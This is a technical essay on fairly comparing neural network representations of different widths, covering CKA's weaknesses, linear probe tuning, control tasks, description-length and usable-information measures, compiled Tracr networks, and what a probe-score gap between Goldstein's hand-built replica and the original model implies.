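Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested this directly in 2021, on the principle that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reuses their tests. The sensitivity test removes more and more principal components from a layer's activations and checks whether the similarity score falls along with a probe's accuracy. The specificity test compares networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Layers in the same position in these networks have similar probe accuracies, so they should also have high similarity scores.

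CKA and CCA often did poorly on the tests by Ding and colleagues, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), CKA still indicated high similarity after removing components had reduced accuracy by more than 15 percent. The example with four inputs would lead us to expect this, because low-variance directions can affect a probe a lot and CKA very little.

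Ding and colleagues also found a weakness in using probe accuracy as the standard. Networks with similar probe accuracies on familiar data often differed widely on unfamiliar kinds of data, so a measure that perfectly tracked probe accuracy on familiar data would have missed those differences.

CKA can also fall when nothing relevant to a probe has changed. Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that moving part of the data can alter CKA drastically while the classes remain linearly separable. A single input is enough. Choose one that a probe classifies correctly and move it very far away from the boundary. The probe's predictions don't change for any input, but the moved point now accounts for nearly all the variance. CKA between the old activations and the new ones approaches, on average over the choice of input,

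√PR / (n − 1),

where PR is the participation ratio of the old activations. For 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 2, this is 0.0014, which is the same as the baseline for a random pairing with such a cloud.

Davari and colleagues could even adjust the activations of several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behavior. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats their set-up with a different similarity measure. CKA kept falling as the changes became larger, while the other measure dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78.

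Similarity and performance are more closely linked if the similarity score allows only the same transformations as the predictor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) tested this for rotations, rotations with scaling, and general linear maps with a shift. As the similarity score approached 1, the probability of similar accuracy also approached 1. But accuracy was often similar even when the score was low, so a low score was not good evidence of a difference in performance.

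### The same function with a CKA near zero

A network's CKA with another also depends on how many copies of each feature it has. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, construct two networks that compute exactly the same function from two features. One has M neurons for the first feature and one for the second, and the other has one for the first and M for the second. Each network divides the outgoing weight equally among the copies, so the copies have no effect on the output. If the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance,

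CKA = 2M / (M² + 1).

| Copies (M) | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

A linear probe with no penalty would do equally well on both networks for any label, because both contain the same two features. A hundred copies of a neuron affect CKA in the same way as one neuron with ten times the activation. Two networks can therefore have a CKA near zero even when probes perform exactly as well on one as on the other and the networks' outputs are identical.

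This could easily affect a comparison between the original's 1,024 MLP neurons and the 26 in Goldstein's replica. If training produced many neurons that respond almost identically to one cut-off and few that respond to another, CKA would be low even if the replica had learned all the right cut-offs.

A CKA very close to 1 is more informative. Yamins and Nayebi prove that it guarantees a small Procrustes error after the best change of scale, so a linear regression can predict most of one network's activations from the other's. But the bound depends on the fourth root of 1 − CKA, so it tightens slowly as CKA approaches 1. In the example with four inputs, where the points are about 1 unit from the centre, a CKA of 0.99995 allows an average error of up to 0.12 per input. The actual error is 0.1, all of it from the coordinate that the narrow network lacks.

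Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing the effect of copies by counting each distinct feature once, scaled to a standard size. They prove that this version of CKA is 1 for two networks whose activations match up to a linear map both before and after a layer of neurons, if every neuron counted has a real effect on the task. In a transformer, this result applies to MLP neurons, and a related result applies to attention heads. It doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, where Goldstein fitted his probes, because the stream has no preferred set of axes and so no distinct features to count.

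Even a corrected score would describe only what can be read from the activations. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance all concern linear read-outs and were not designed to show that two networks have the same internal circuits. Showing that requires tests that intervene on the networks, such as stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a fitted map into the later layers of another.

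## How can two networks of different widths be probed fairly?

Similarity measures such as CKA average over many labels, so anyone interested in one particular label still has to fit probes. Both probes need the same inputs, label, train-test split, classifier family and tuning effort. The widths and coordinates need not match, because a converged linear probe with no penalty gives the same scores after any invertible linear map of the activations.

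Tuning the probes with equal effort means choosing a separate penalty for each network from an equally wide range, because the same penalty is harsher on a network with smaller activations. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, recommend treating normalisation the same way. They compared nine methods of turning a sentence into a list of numbers, and normalising the lists changed how some of the methods ranked.

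In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) tuned every classifier by cross-validation and averaged its accuracy over ten training runs. On one task, the accuracy of one type of classifier varied by as much as 8% between runs. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so such variation in a linear probe would suggest that some runs hadn't converged.

Zhou and Srikumar also object to using only linear probes, because one representation may suit a linear classifier and another a non-linear one. Eger and colleagues suggest reporting both logistic regression and an MLP. On Casper's task, though, an MLP probe would remove most of the difference in probe accuracy between the networks. The networks' own MLPs turn the post-attention residual stream into correct answers for 98.6% and 100% of pairs, and an MLP probe of similar size could do about as well. A gap in linear probe accuracy on this task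 therefore shows only how well linear classifiers can use each network's representation.

### Should the widths be matched?

Eger and colleagues argue that representations should be compared at the same size. The sentence representations they studied had between 300 and 4,096 dimensions, and logistic regression tended to do better on longer ones, with diminishing returns. When they trained larger word vectors and simply averaged them, two more elaborate methods had little or no advantage over averages of the same size.

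Researchers can train word vectors at any size, but Goldstein's original model exists only at width 128 and his replica only at width 30. Matching them means shrinking the original or enlarging the replica.

PCA can shrink the original network's representation to its top 30 principal components, but this can discard information the probe needs, because PCA ranks directions by variance regardless of the label. In the earlier example with four inputs, the wide network's second coordinate, which was multiplied by 0.1, had 1% of the variance but completely determined the label. Reducing that network to one component lowers the best probe's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

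Researchers often reduce activations this way before probing. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses 64 components, partly to make comparisons consistent, and shows that the resulting probe is equivalent to a full-width probe with zero weight on everything outside those components. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reduces 10,752 dimensions to 128 and keeps 52.7% of the variance. That percentage doesn't measure how much information about the label survived.

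A sweep over the number of components is more informative. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the highest accuracy for each label varied by no more than 5 points between 4 and 64 components. Variation of that size is unlikely to change conclusions about large effects, but it could obscure the 1.2-point gap between Goldstein's original and his second version.

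*Beyond Decodability* (2026) used PCA to measure the effect of dimensionality in a regression that predicts a speech model's activations from several groups of features. One group represents words in 100 dimensions. Reducing it to 25 dimensions left about 57% of its contribution, and reducing it to 10 left about 29%. The paper concludes that much of the contribution reflected dimensionality. But the discarded components also contained information about words, so the test can't separate the effect of reducing dimensionality from the effect of losing that information.

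For the original model, PCA is probably safer than usual. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced all but the top two components with values from other inputs, and the network kept about 97% of its performance. A linear probe might still use some smaller components to fit the irregular rows.

Random projection onto 30 directions doesn't favour high-variance directions, but it can weaken the signal. Suppose two classes have normally distributed activations with equal noise in all 128 directions. The projection keeps on average 30/128, or 23%, of the squared distance between the class averages, while the noise in each remaining direction stays the same. A probe that was 95% accurate would fall to about 79%. If the activations lie in a subspace of 30 or fewer dimensions, however, a random projection almost certainly loses nothing that a linear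 probe could use.

Padding the replica's activations with 98 zeros has no effect on any probe. Padding them with 98 random numbers, drawn afresh for each input, gives the probe more noise to fit. Drawing the numbers once for each value of x would be worse, because they would then identify x. The replica would have 124 numbers for each of the 113 rows, so a probe could give the rows any set of scores, even the 43 single-coloured rows for which Goldstein's construction provides only two distinct codes.

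Training new copies of the original at width 30 avoids all these problems, as long as the narrower networks still learn the task. It would show how width affects the probe scores of trained networks. But the copies might solve the task differently, so we can't infer from them what the original itself would have scored.

When retraining is impossible, it is better to keep the widths unchanged and correct the score. The researcher can then tune the number of components for each network, along with the other settings. In tests on Pythia models, Njaradi and colleagues found that tuning this number always did at least as well as using the full width.

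### Control tasks

A probe can predict whether a word is a noun or a verb by memorising the usual answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. In their control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define

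selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with an embedding layer and two further layers.

| Probe | Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy, and layer 2 has much higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify in layer 1, which would help a probe with both tasks.

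*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because the best model for it is a pure memoriser, so the task doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about a random task.

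Researchers still use control tasks but don't always define them the same way. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) keeps one random tag per word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes random labels for inputs. If each input gets its own label, the control measures only how well the probe fits noise, and the probe's accuracy on held-out data is at chance. The probe can also score well on held-out data if all occurrences of a word share a label.

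*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to test whether its probes rely only on a state's position in the reasoning. The probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 on the AUROC scale for one model and 0.263 for the other.

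For Casper's task, the equivalent of a random tag for each word is a random colour for each row. With fixed attention, a probe of the original could get nearly all the random colours right, because it has 128 numbers to separate 113 rows. A probe of the replica could get at most about 84% right on average, because 43 rows share only two codes. Subtracting these figures from Goldstein's scores gives a selectivity of about −15 for the original and at least 0 for the second version of the replica. The original therefore trails by almost 15 points on selectivity, although it leads by 1.2 points on the raw scores.

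Subtracting the control score from the probe's accuracy is too harsh, because it penalises the original for representing every value of x separately. Reporting the two scores side by side is more useful, since the control score shows how much of the accuracy could come from memorised rows.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much data a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine two people who both have the activations, only one of whom has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible:

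1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both people fit the same probe to these labels.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block of labels. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. Both refit the probe to everything sent so far, and they continue until no labels are left.

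The total is the online code length,

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe fitted to the earlier blocks),

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block. Voita and Titov let the blocks grow from 0.1% of the data to half of it. They also tested a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly, and got similar results.

On ELMo's embedding layer, an MLP probe scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. This code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed and lower accuracy with another, but its code was clearly shorter (96 kilobits against 115).

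Recent papers still use the method, including *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

When networks differ in width, code length counts the extra dimensions against the wider one. By a standard approximation for large samples, each adjustable weight in a probe without a penalty adds about ½ log₂n bits when n labels are sent. The original's 98 extra weights would add about 670 bits for Casper's 12,769 labels, which take 12,769 bits to send without a probe. With only 200 labels the approximation is unreliable, but the extra weights could easily add more bits than they save. Counting these bits makes sense when measuring how easily someone could learn to read the label, but it is misleading when testing whether the label is linearly decodable at all.

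### Learning curves

Accuracy and code length both depend on the size of the data set. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing the size can reverse a ranking of representations. In one of its examples, the label is the parity of a subset of the input's d bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1). One representation is a single bit that equals the label most of the time, and another is the full list of d bits. The single bit is better when there are few examples, but with many more than d, a suitable learner can work out the rule from the full list and make no errors.

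They found the same kind of reversal with real data when they trained probes to recognise handwritten digits.

| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder trained on digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

The autoencoder was best with 60 examples and worst with 31,936. It also had the shortest code length with 60 examples, but the photograph network had the shortest with 31,936. For parts of speech in ELMo, the embedding layer had the shortest code length with 461 examples, and layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838.

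Whitney and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a target loss ε first. The ε sample complexity, shown in the last column, is

the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε,

where L(n) is the expected loss on new data after training on n examples. A related measure, surplus description length, adds up L(n) − ε over all the sample sizes at which the loss is still above the target. If the data run out first, both measures give a lower bound instead of a premature ranking.

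The target can also be an accuracy. On Casper's task, one could count how many cells of the image each probe needs to reach 80%. A target of 99% would be useless, because a linear probe might never reach it on either network.

### Usable information beyond a baseline

Usable information puts the score in bits. If V is a family of predictors, such as all linear probes, the usable information in activations Z about a label Y is

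I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve from Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without Z. For Casper's correct answers, of which 57.2% are 0, H_V(Y) is 0.985 bits per cell. A probe with an average loss of 0.6 bits on new data would indicate about 0.985 − 0.6 = 0.385 bits of linearly usable information.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend this to information that a baseline B doesn't already provide. One probe receives B and Z side by side, and another receives B with zeros in place of Z. The difference in performance,

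Perf([B; Z]) − Perf([B; 0]),

estimates the conditional information I_V(Z → Y | B). Simply subtracting the score of B from the score of Z is different, because it penalises Z for lacking anything that B contains.

With ELMo's embedding layer as the baseline, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half the original difference between the layers came from layer 2 losing information that was already in the embeddings.

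A good baseline for Casper's task is a one-hot code for x, a list of 113 numbers with a 1 for the current x and 0 everywhere else. With this list added, a probe of either network can give each row any score, so it no longer matters how many numbers each network stores for x. The remaining difference comes from how the networks represent y and combine it with x. The best linear classifier for the first version of the replica could then reach the 93.7% that is possible when scores rise steadily with y.

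The networks can also serve as baselines for each other. The difference in loss between a probe of all 158 numbers and a probe of the replica's 30 measures what the original adds. Replacing the replica's 30 numbers with the original's 128 in this comparison measures what the replica adds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* calls two representations functionally similar for a given label and family of predictors only if both differences are zero. The networks can have unequal widths because each comparison is between losses on the same label.

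### A protocol for Casper's task

These methods can be combined into a procedure for repeating Goldstein's comparison:

1. Use the correct answers as the label for every network. The original's own answers differ from them on 1.4% of pairs. Its own answers can serve as a second label, reported separately.
2. Divide the 12,769 cells into five parts. Fit each probe on four parts, test it on the fifth and rotate, using the same parts for every network.
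3. Drop coordinates that never vary, such as the replica's three position dimensions, and standardise the rest using only the training cells.
4. Choose the penalty separately for each network by cross-validation within the training cells, over a range that includes almost no penalty.
5. Check that the fit has converged by using two solvers or starting points.
6. Fit the same probes to shuffled labels, to random row colours and to the activations of untrained copies of the original.
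7. Probe one-hot codes for x alone, and for x and y together.
8. Repeat everything on at least ten copies of the original trained from different random seeds, and on several trained copies of width 30.

The two versions of the replica are an extra test of step 5, because converged probes with no penalty must score the same on both. If the new procedure also gives 75.5% for one and 84.0% for the other, the procedure is faulty.

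Goldstein wasn't sure whether it was fair to fit the probe without holding out data. His 12,769 pairs are all the inputs that exist, so accuracy on the full set is a fair measure of how well a linear boundary can separate them. Accuracy on held-out pairs shows whether the boundary follows a pattern or fits individual pairs.

Holding out whole rows would be a much harder test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* does something similar by keeping all variants of a question in the same part of the data. On Casper's task, a probe of the original network would have 128 numbers to fit about 90 training rows, so width would again matter a lot.

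Casper trained the original network on about half the pairs, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't know which ones, so the network may have memorised a cell that is new to the probe. Researchers who trained new copies would know the split and could score the cells the network was trained on separately from the rest.

#### The one-hot ceiling

A linear probe of one-hot codes for x and y has one weight for each of the 226 entries in those codes, so its scores can be any sum f(x) + g(y). A probe of any other representation that adds separate contributions from x and y cannot reach a lower unpenalised logistic loss on the same training cells, whatever the representation's width. This limit does not strictly apply to accuracy, or to the full original model, whose attention varies with the input.

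The one-hot probes also provide a scale for judging the scores. A probe can reach 84.9% with x alone and at least 93.7% with both numbers. Goldstein's scores of 85.2% and 84.0% are both close to the lower figure.

#### Variation between seeds

Goldstein compared his replica with one trained network, but another run of the same training would have produced different activations and probably a different probe score. Suppose ten such runs gave scores that were roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s. The usual 95% range for the score of one further run would extend about 2.4s on either side of their average. A gap of 1.2 points would fall outside this range only if s were below 0.5 points, while a gap of 9.7 points would fall outside it if s were below 4.1.

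The trained copies can also test the procedure itself. If a researcher treats each copy in turn as the replica, the procedure should rarely report a difference from the others. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, show why such tests are worthwhile. They fitted 20 vision models to millions of human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial judgments, and refitted all 20 to see whether the generating model predicted those judgments best. Even with millions of judgments and held-out test data, it did so less than 80% of the time. They linked the mistakes mainly to changes in geometry caused by the linear fit and also to the effective dimension of the fitted representations.

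### Which steps matter most?

The answer depends on how many cells the probe is trained on.

| Step | About 12,769 cells | 200 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out data | Removes an advantage of at most about 2 points for the wider network | Essential, since width alone can be worth 25 points on random labels |
| Use correct answers | Matters, because 1.4 points is more than the smaller gap | Affects about three training labels |
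| Tune the penalty | Matters mainly because the coordinates have different scales | Also needed to limit overfitting at width 128 |
| Check convergence | Essential, as it may explain the 8.5 points between the replica's versions | Still necessary |
| Compare seeds | Essential for judging a gap of 1 or 2 points | Needed, along with repeated draws of the 200 cells |

With nearly all the cells, checking convergence and comparing seeds matter most. Control tasks for individual cells add little at that sample size, but random row colours are still informative.

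The main problem with training on only 200 cells is that they cover too little of the image. A random sample would miss about 19 of the 113 rows, and most of the others would appear only once or twice. Testing on the other 12,569 cells would give a precise score, but that score would depend heavily on which 200 cells were drawn. A learning curve averaged over many draws would show whether the wider network scored lower only because its probe needed more examples.

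## Does a lower probe score show that the replica is wrong or less interpretable?

Goldstein concluded from his probes that the replica's embeddings did not match the original's, that the replica relied more on its MLP, and that embeddings are probably harder to interpret than he had proposed. The 75.5% score that led to these conclusions probably came from a faulty fit, but someone could reason the same way from a gap that a better procedure had confirmed.

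A lower linear probe score after attention doesn't necessarily mean that the MLP has more left to do. The best linear classifier is equally accurate on both versions of the replica, so both leave the same amount for a non-linear layer. But judged by the probe score, the MLP supplies the last 24.5 points in the first version and the last 16.0 in the second.

### One function, many representations

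Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far a network's function determines its representation. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so the activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. They described every pair W₁, W₂ that minimizes squared error on the training data.

Applying an invertible linear map to the hidden activations leaves the output unchanged if the next layer's weights, W₂, undo the map. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels their effect. For a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' activations in the shape of an elephant, and the outputs were still optimal. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a different function with the same representation.

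They compared four sets of optimal solutions, where "smallest" refers to the sum of squared entries.

| Solutions | Extra requirement | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Smallest W₂W₁ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest activations and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

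When they used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, the accuracy depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. The predictions were worst when a minimum-norm network was used to predict a least-squares one, because the least-squares network also carried irrelevant parts of the input. Goldstein's two networks have a similar asymmetry, because the original distinguishes rows that the replica merges.

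These results don't directly explain a gap like Goldstein's. In a linear network, W₂ is a linear decoder of the output, so a newly fitted probe can always recover the network's answer. Only labels that depend on other parts of the input can become easier or harder to decode. In a transformer, an MLP comes after the point where Goldstein fitted his probes, so even the network's answer may not be linearly decodable there.

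Braun and colleagues also looked for pressures that would narrow the choice of representation. Good performance on new data did not narrow it, and neither did robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights did. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs, and only the minimum-representation-norm solutions make this as small as possible.

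Networks with the same output can differ in how sensitive they are to errors in their weights. For example, a two-layer network with a single input of 1 and one weight per layer, q and 1/q, outputs 1 for any nonzero q. Small errors of equal variance in both weights add an expected squared error proportional to q² + 1/q². This is 2 for q = 1 and about 100 for q = 10, so the same weight errors add about fifty times as much expected squared error in the second network.

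They checked the pattern in a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They could rearrange its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. They also rescaled neurons, duplicated them and added useless ones without changing the network's function at all. All three kinds of altered network got worse faster than the original when noise was added to the weights, although averaging gave the duplicated neurons some protection.

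Training often favours small weights, which may push trained networks towards similar representations. Goldstein's hand-built replica was not under this pressure. So we should expect a hand-built network to represent its inputs differently from a trained one, even if both compute the same function.

### How compiled networks store their variables

Two networks that compute the same function may use different algorithms, so a closer test is whether networks that use the same algorithm can have different probe scores. Compiled networks suit this test because their algorithm is known. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to attention and MLP layers. Lindner and colleagues designed Tracr to reserve an orthogonal subspace for each variable in every layer, including layers that never use the variable. A categorical variable gets one coordinate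 for each possible value, and a numerical variable gets a single coordinate.

People who set weights by hand, including Goldstein, often keep variables separate too. In *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, an online tutorial on writing weights for language tasks, the vector for "cat" has a 1 on three named axes, which represent the word itself, singular and noun. Trained networks usually use fewer dimensions by having variables share them.

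Aligning variables with coordinates cannot by itself cause a difference in probe scores. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating a compiled network can move its variables off the coordinate axes, and a rotation doesn't affect the accuracy of a linear probe. The score can change if the network drops a variable or encodes it differently, and Lindner and colleagues saw both when they compressed their compiled networks.

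A single matrix W translates between the compiled network's wide residual stream and a narrower one. The layers read from and write to the narrow stream through W. Gradient descent trains only W, so that the compressed network matches the compiled network's final output and its output at each layer.

One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its compiled network has a width of 14, and compressing it to 6 dimensions hardly affected its performance. At 8 dimensions, the compression matrix W kept the variables needed for the calculation and discarded those identifying the tokens "a", "b" and "c". A probe could distinguish "a" from "b" perfectly in the compiled network but would do little better than chance in the compressed one, although both networks calculate the same fraction from the same intermediate variables.

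The encoding changed in another program, which sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller to find its target position, then moves it there. The compiled network stores the target position as a category. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled network's stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed network seemed to store as a single number.

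This change alone can produce a large gap in probe scores. Suppose the list has five numbers, with target positions 0 to 4. The table gives the best possible accuracy of a linear probe whose only input is the stored position.

| Label | Stored as a category | Stored as one number |
|---|---|---|
| Is the position 2 or higher? | 100% | 100% |
| Is it exactly 2? | 100% | 80% |
| Is it even? | 100% | 60% |

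Both networks count and then move, but their probe scores differ by up to 40 points. Lindner and colleagues concluded that a compressed network may no longer be faithful to its program. Whether such a network uses a different mechanism depends on whether the program's description includes the encoding or only the steps.

Building a network by hand also leaves open many choices that training would settle. A commenter on *Teaser*, an earlier post in the same series as the tutorial, hand-coded a network that moved optimally through a grid. It only had to give the best move the highest score, so its scores for different moves were often nearly equal. Gradient descent later learned a very different algorithm, with scores further apart, because larger gaps reduced the loss.

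### More realistic replicas

Even after compression, a Tracr network has components that consist entirely of zeros. *InterpBench* takes a different approach and trains a new network to copy a compiled one's internal structure. Each attention head and MLP of the compiled network gets a counterpart in the new one. Training then works by swapping:

1. Run both networks on one input, but replace a component's output with the output it would give for a second input.
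2. Do the same to its counterpart in the new network, and train the new network to give the same answer as the compiled one.
3. Swap the outputs of components that have no counterpart, and penalise the new network if its answer is no longer correct.

Without the third step, spare components influenced the answer. With it, the 16 main networks passed both kinds of swap test on all validation examples, and their weights were distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. But setting a spare component to zero, instead of swapping its output, could still change the answer. The full collection has 86 very small networks, each of which performs only one task.

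The swaps control which component carries a variable but not how that component encodes it. Even these more realistic copies could therefore have different probe scores from the compiled networks they imitate.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used the collection as an answer key. It labelled 163 components in 84 of the networks and tested whether language models could work out what each one does. Other researchers have started to compile into existing models. Tracr assumes a transformer without the normalisation layers and position encodings of current language models, whereas *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits directly into a pretrained model's weights.

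Compilation is still limited, mainly by the size of the programs and the variety of operations, according to the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026). *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reversed the process, recovering short programs from small trained transformers that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. The method failed on transformers that couldn't handle longer inputs, so some trained networks may not contain a short program for a replica to copy.

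### How much should a gap change our minds?

Since networks with the same algorithm can have different probe scores, a gap can't prove that a replica is wrong. It could still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds after = odds before × P(gap | same algorithm) / P(gap | different algorithm).

The odds here are the odds that the replica uses the same algorithm as the original. The gap lowers them only if the fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is below 1. The ratio can be small only if replicas with the right algorithm rarely show such a large gap. The table starts from 80% confidence that the replica has the right algorithm, and uses invented probabilities.

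| Chance of the gap if the algorithm is the same | Chance if it is different | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 80% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 76% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 29% |

Goldstein became "slighty less confident", which suggests a ratio like the one in the second row. His experiment gives a rough idea of the first column. His procedure gave scores 8.5 points apart to the two versions of his replica, which implement the same algorithm, and the gap that worried him was 9.7 points. A gap of this size was therefore not rare between networks that share an algorithm when tested with that procedure, so his confidence should hardly have changed.

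A sound procedure would have to fill the first column by probing many networks that implement the same algorithm in different ways. Networks trained like those in *InterpBench* would be suitable because they share a circuit by construction. Natural variation may also be large, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally distinct circuits for the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

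A better statistic would stay the same across implementations of an algorithm and change when the algorithm changed. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) recommends basing explanations on such quantities. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) offers one for addition modulo p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by p. A lookup table and a general rule can give identical predictions, but changing one entry of the table doesn't affect the others, whereas changing the rule affects many cases at once.

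Lžičař counts the independent ways in which small changes can alter the predictions. The table has p²(p − 1) and the rule has p − 1, which is 1,430,128 and 112 for p = 113. Rewriting the weights without changing the mechanism can change probe accuracy but not this count. However, the count relies on a symmetry of modular addition that Casper's rule lacks, and Lžičař also reports control experiments in which the method could not distinguish the mechanisms.

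### When the replica is meant to copy the representation

A lower probe score is much stronger evidence that the replica is wrong if the replica is supposed to reproduce the original's activations at the probed layer. If the two sets of activations are the same up to an invertible linear map, the best linear classifier must be equally accurate on both, for every label. A single well-measured gap in accuracy on the same inputs and labels would therefore refute the claim that such a map exists.

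Goldstein's hypothesis relied heavily on the embeddings, where he wrote that "most of the magic" happened. It is therefore reasonable to infer his first conclusion, that the replica's embeddings don't match the original's, from a real gap in probe scores. Concluding that the algorithm is wrong requires a further inference.

A more modest hypothesis is that some linear map recovers the replica's activations from the original's, though the original may also hold information that the replica lacks. Every linear classifier on the replica would then have an equivalent on the original, so the original's best accuracy couldn't be lower than the replica's on any label. A lower score for the replica is compatible with this hypothesis, and only a higher one would be a problem for it.

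| Label | Original | Replica | Compatible with the modest hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value of x | 100% | at most 64% | Yes |
| Exact value of y | 78% | 100% | No |

The replica's figures are calculated from its construction. The 36-point gap for x rules out an exact match between the two representations, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm, which doesn't require distinguishing one all-black row from another. The original began training with a different list of numbers for each x, and training may never have favored merging them.

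The gap for y is smaller but more informative, because it suggests that the original doesn't store y exactly. The true gap could be smaller, since the best read-out might do better than the one Goldstein fitted. The result supports his account that the original counts imperfectly, but it also shows that the replica is wrong in one detail.

In his later post, *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2*, he adds that the original never makes a mistake on rows of a single colour, makes some on rows with one colour change, and tends to make more on rows with two. An imprecise y would cause this, since only rows that change colour depend on it. But a network that interpolated between training examples would probably make the same kinds of mistakes. Goldstein suggests that both accounts could be partly true, with the network using a coherent method for each row's colour pattern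 and interpolation for the cut-offs.

The same post describes a difference that no probe score could have revealed. Goldstein picked four of the original's 1,024 MLP neurons and added up their contributions, leaving out the other neurons, the residual stream and a bias. The sum matched 98.7% of the network's answers. One neuron pushes the answer towards white across whole rows, one towards white from the right, and two towards black from the left and from the right. The network seems to produce a black-white-black row by making the whole row white and then overriding both ends with black.

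The replica instead uses a pair of neurons at each cut-off. If Goldstein's reading is correct, the replica's general approach is right, but it combines the colours differently. The evidence is weakest for rows with two changes, because the four neurons alone reproduce many of them badly. Goldstein also says he has not independently validated the mechanism.

### Is a network with a lower score harder to interpret?

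The replica is about as interpretable as a neural network can be, because Goldstein chose every dimension and every weight and can explain each one. The trained network has a higher probe score even though he did not fully understand it, so probe accuracy does not measure interpretability.

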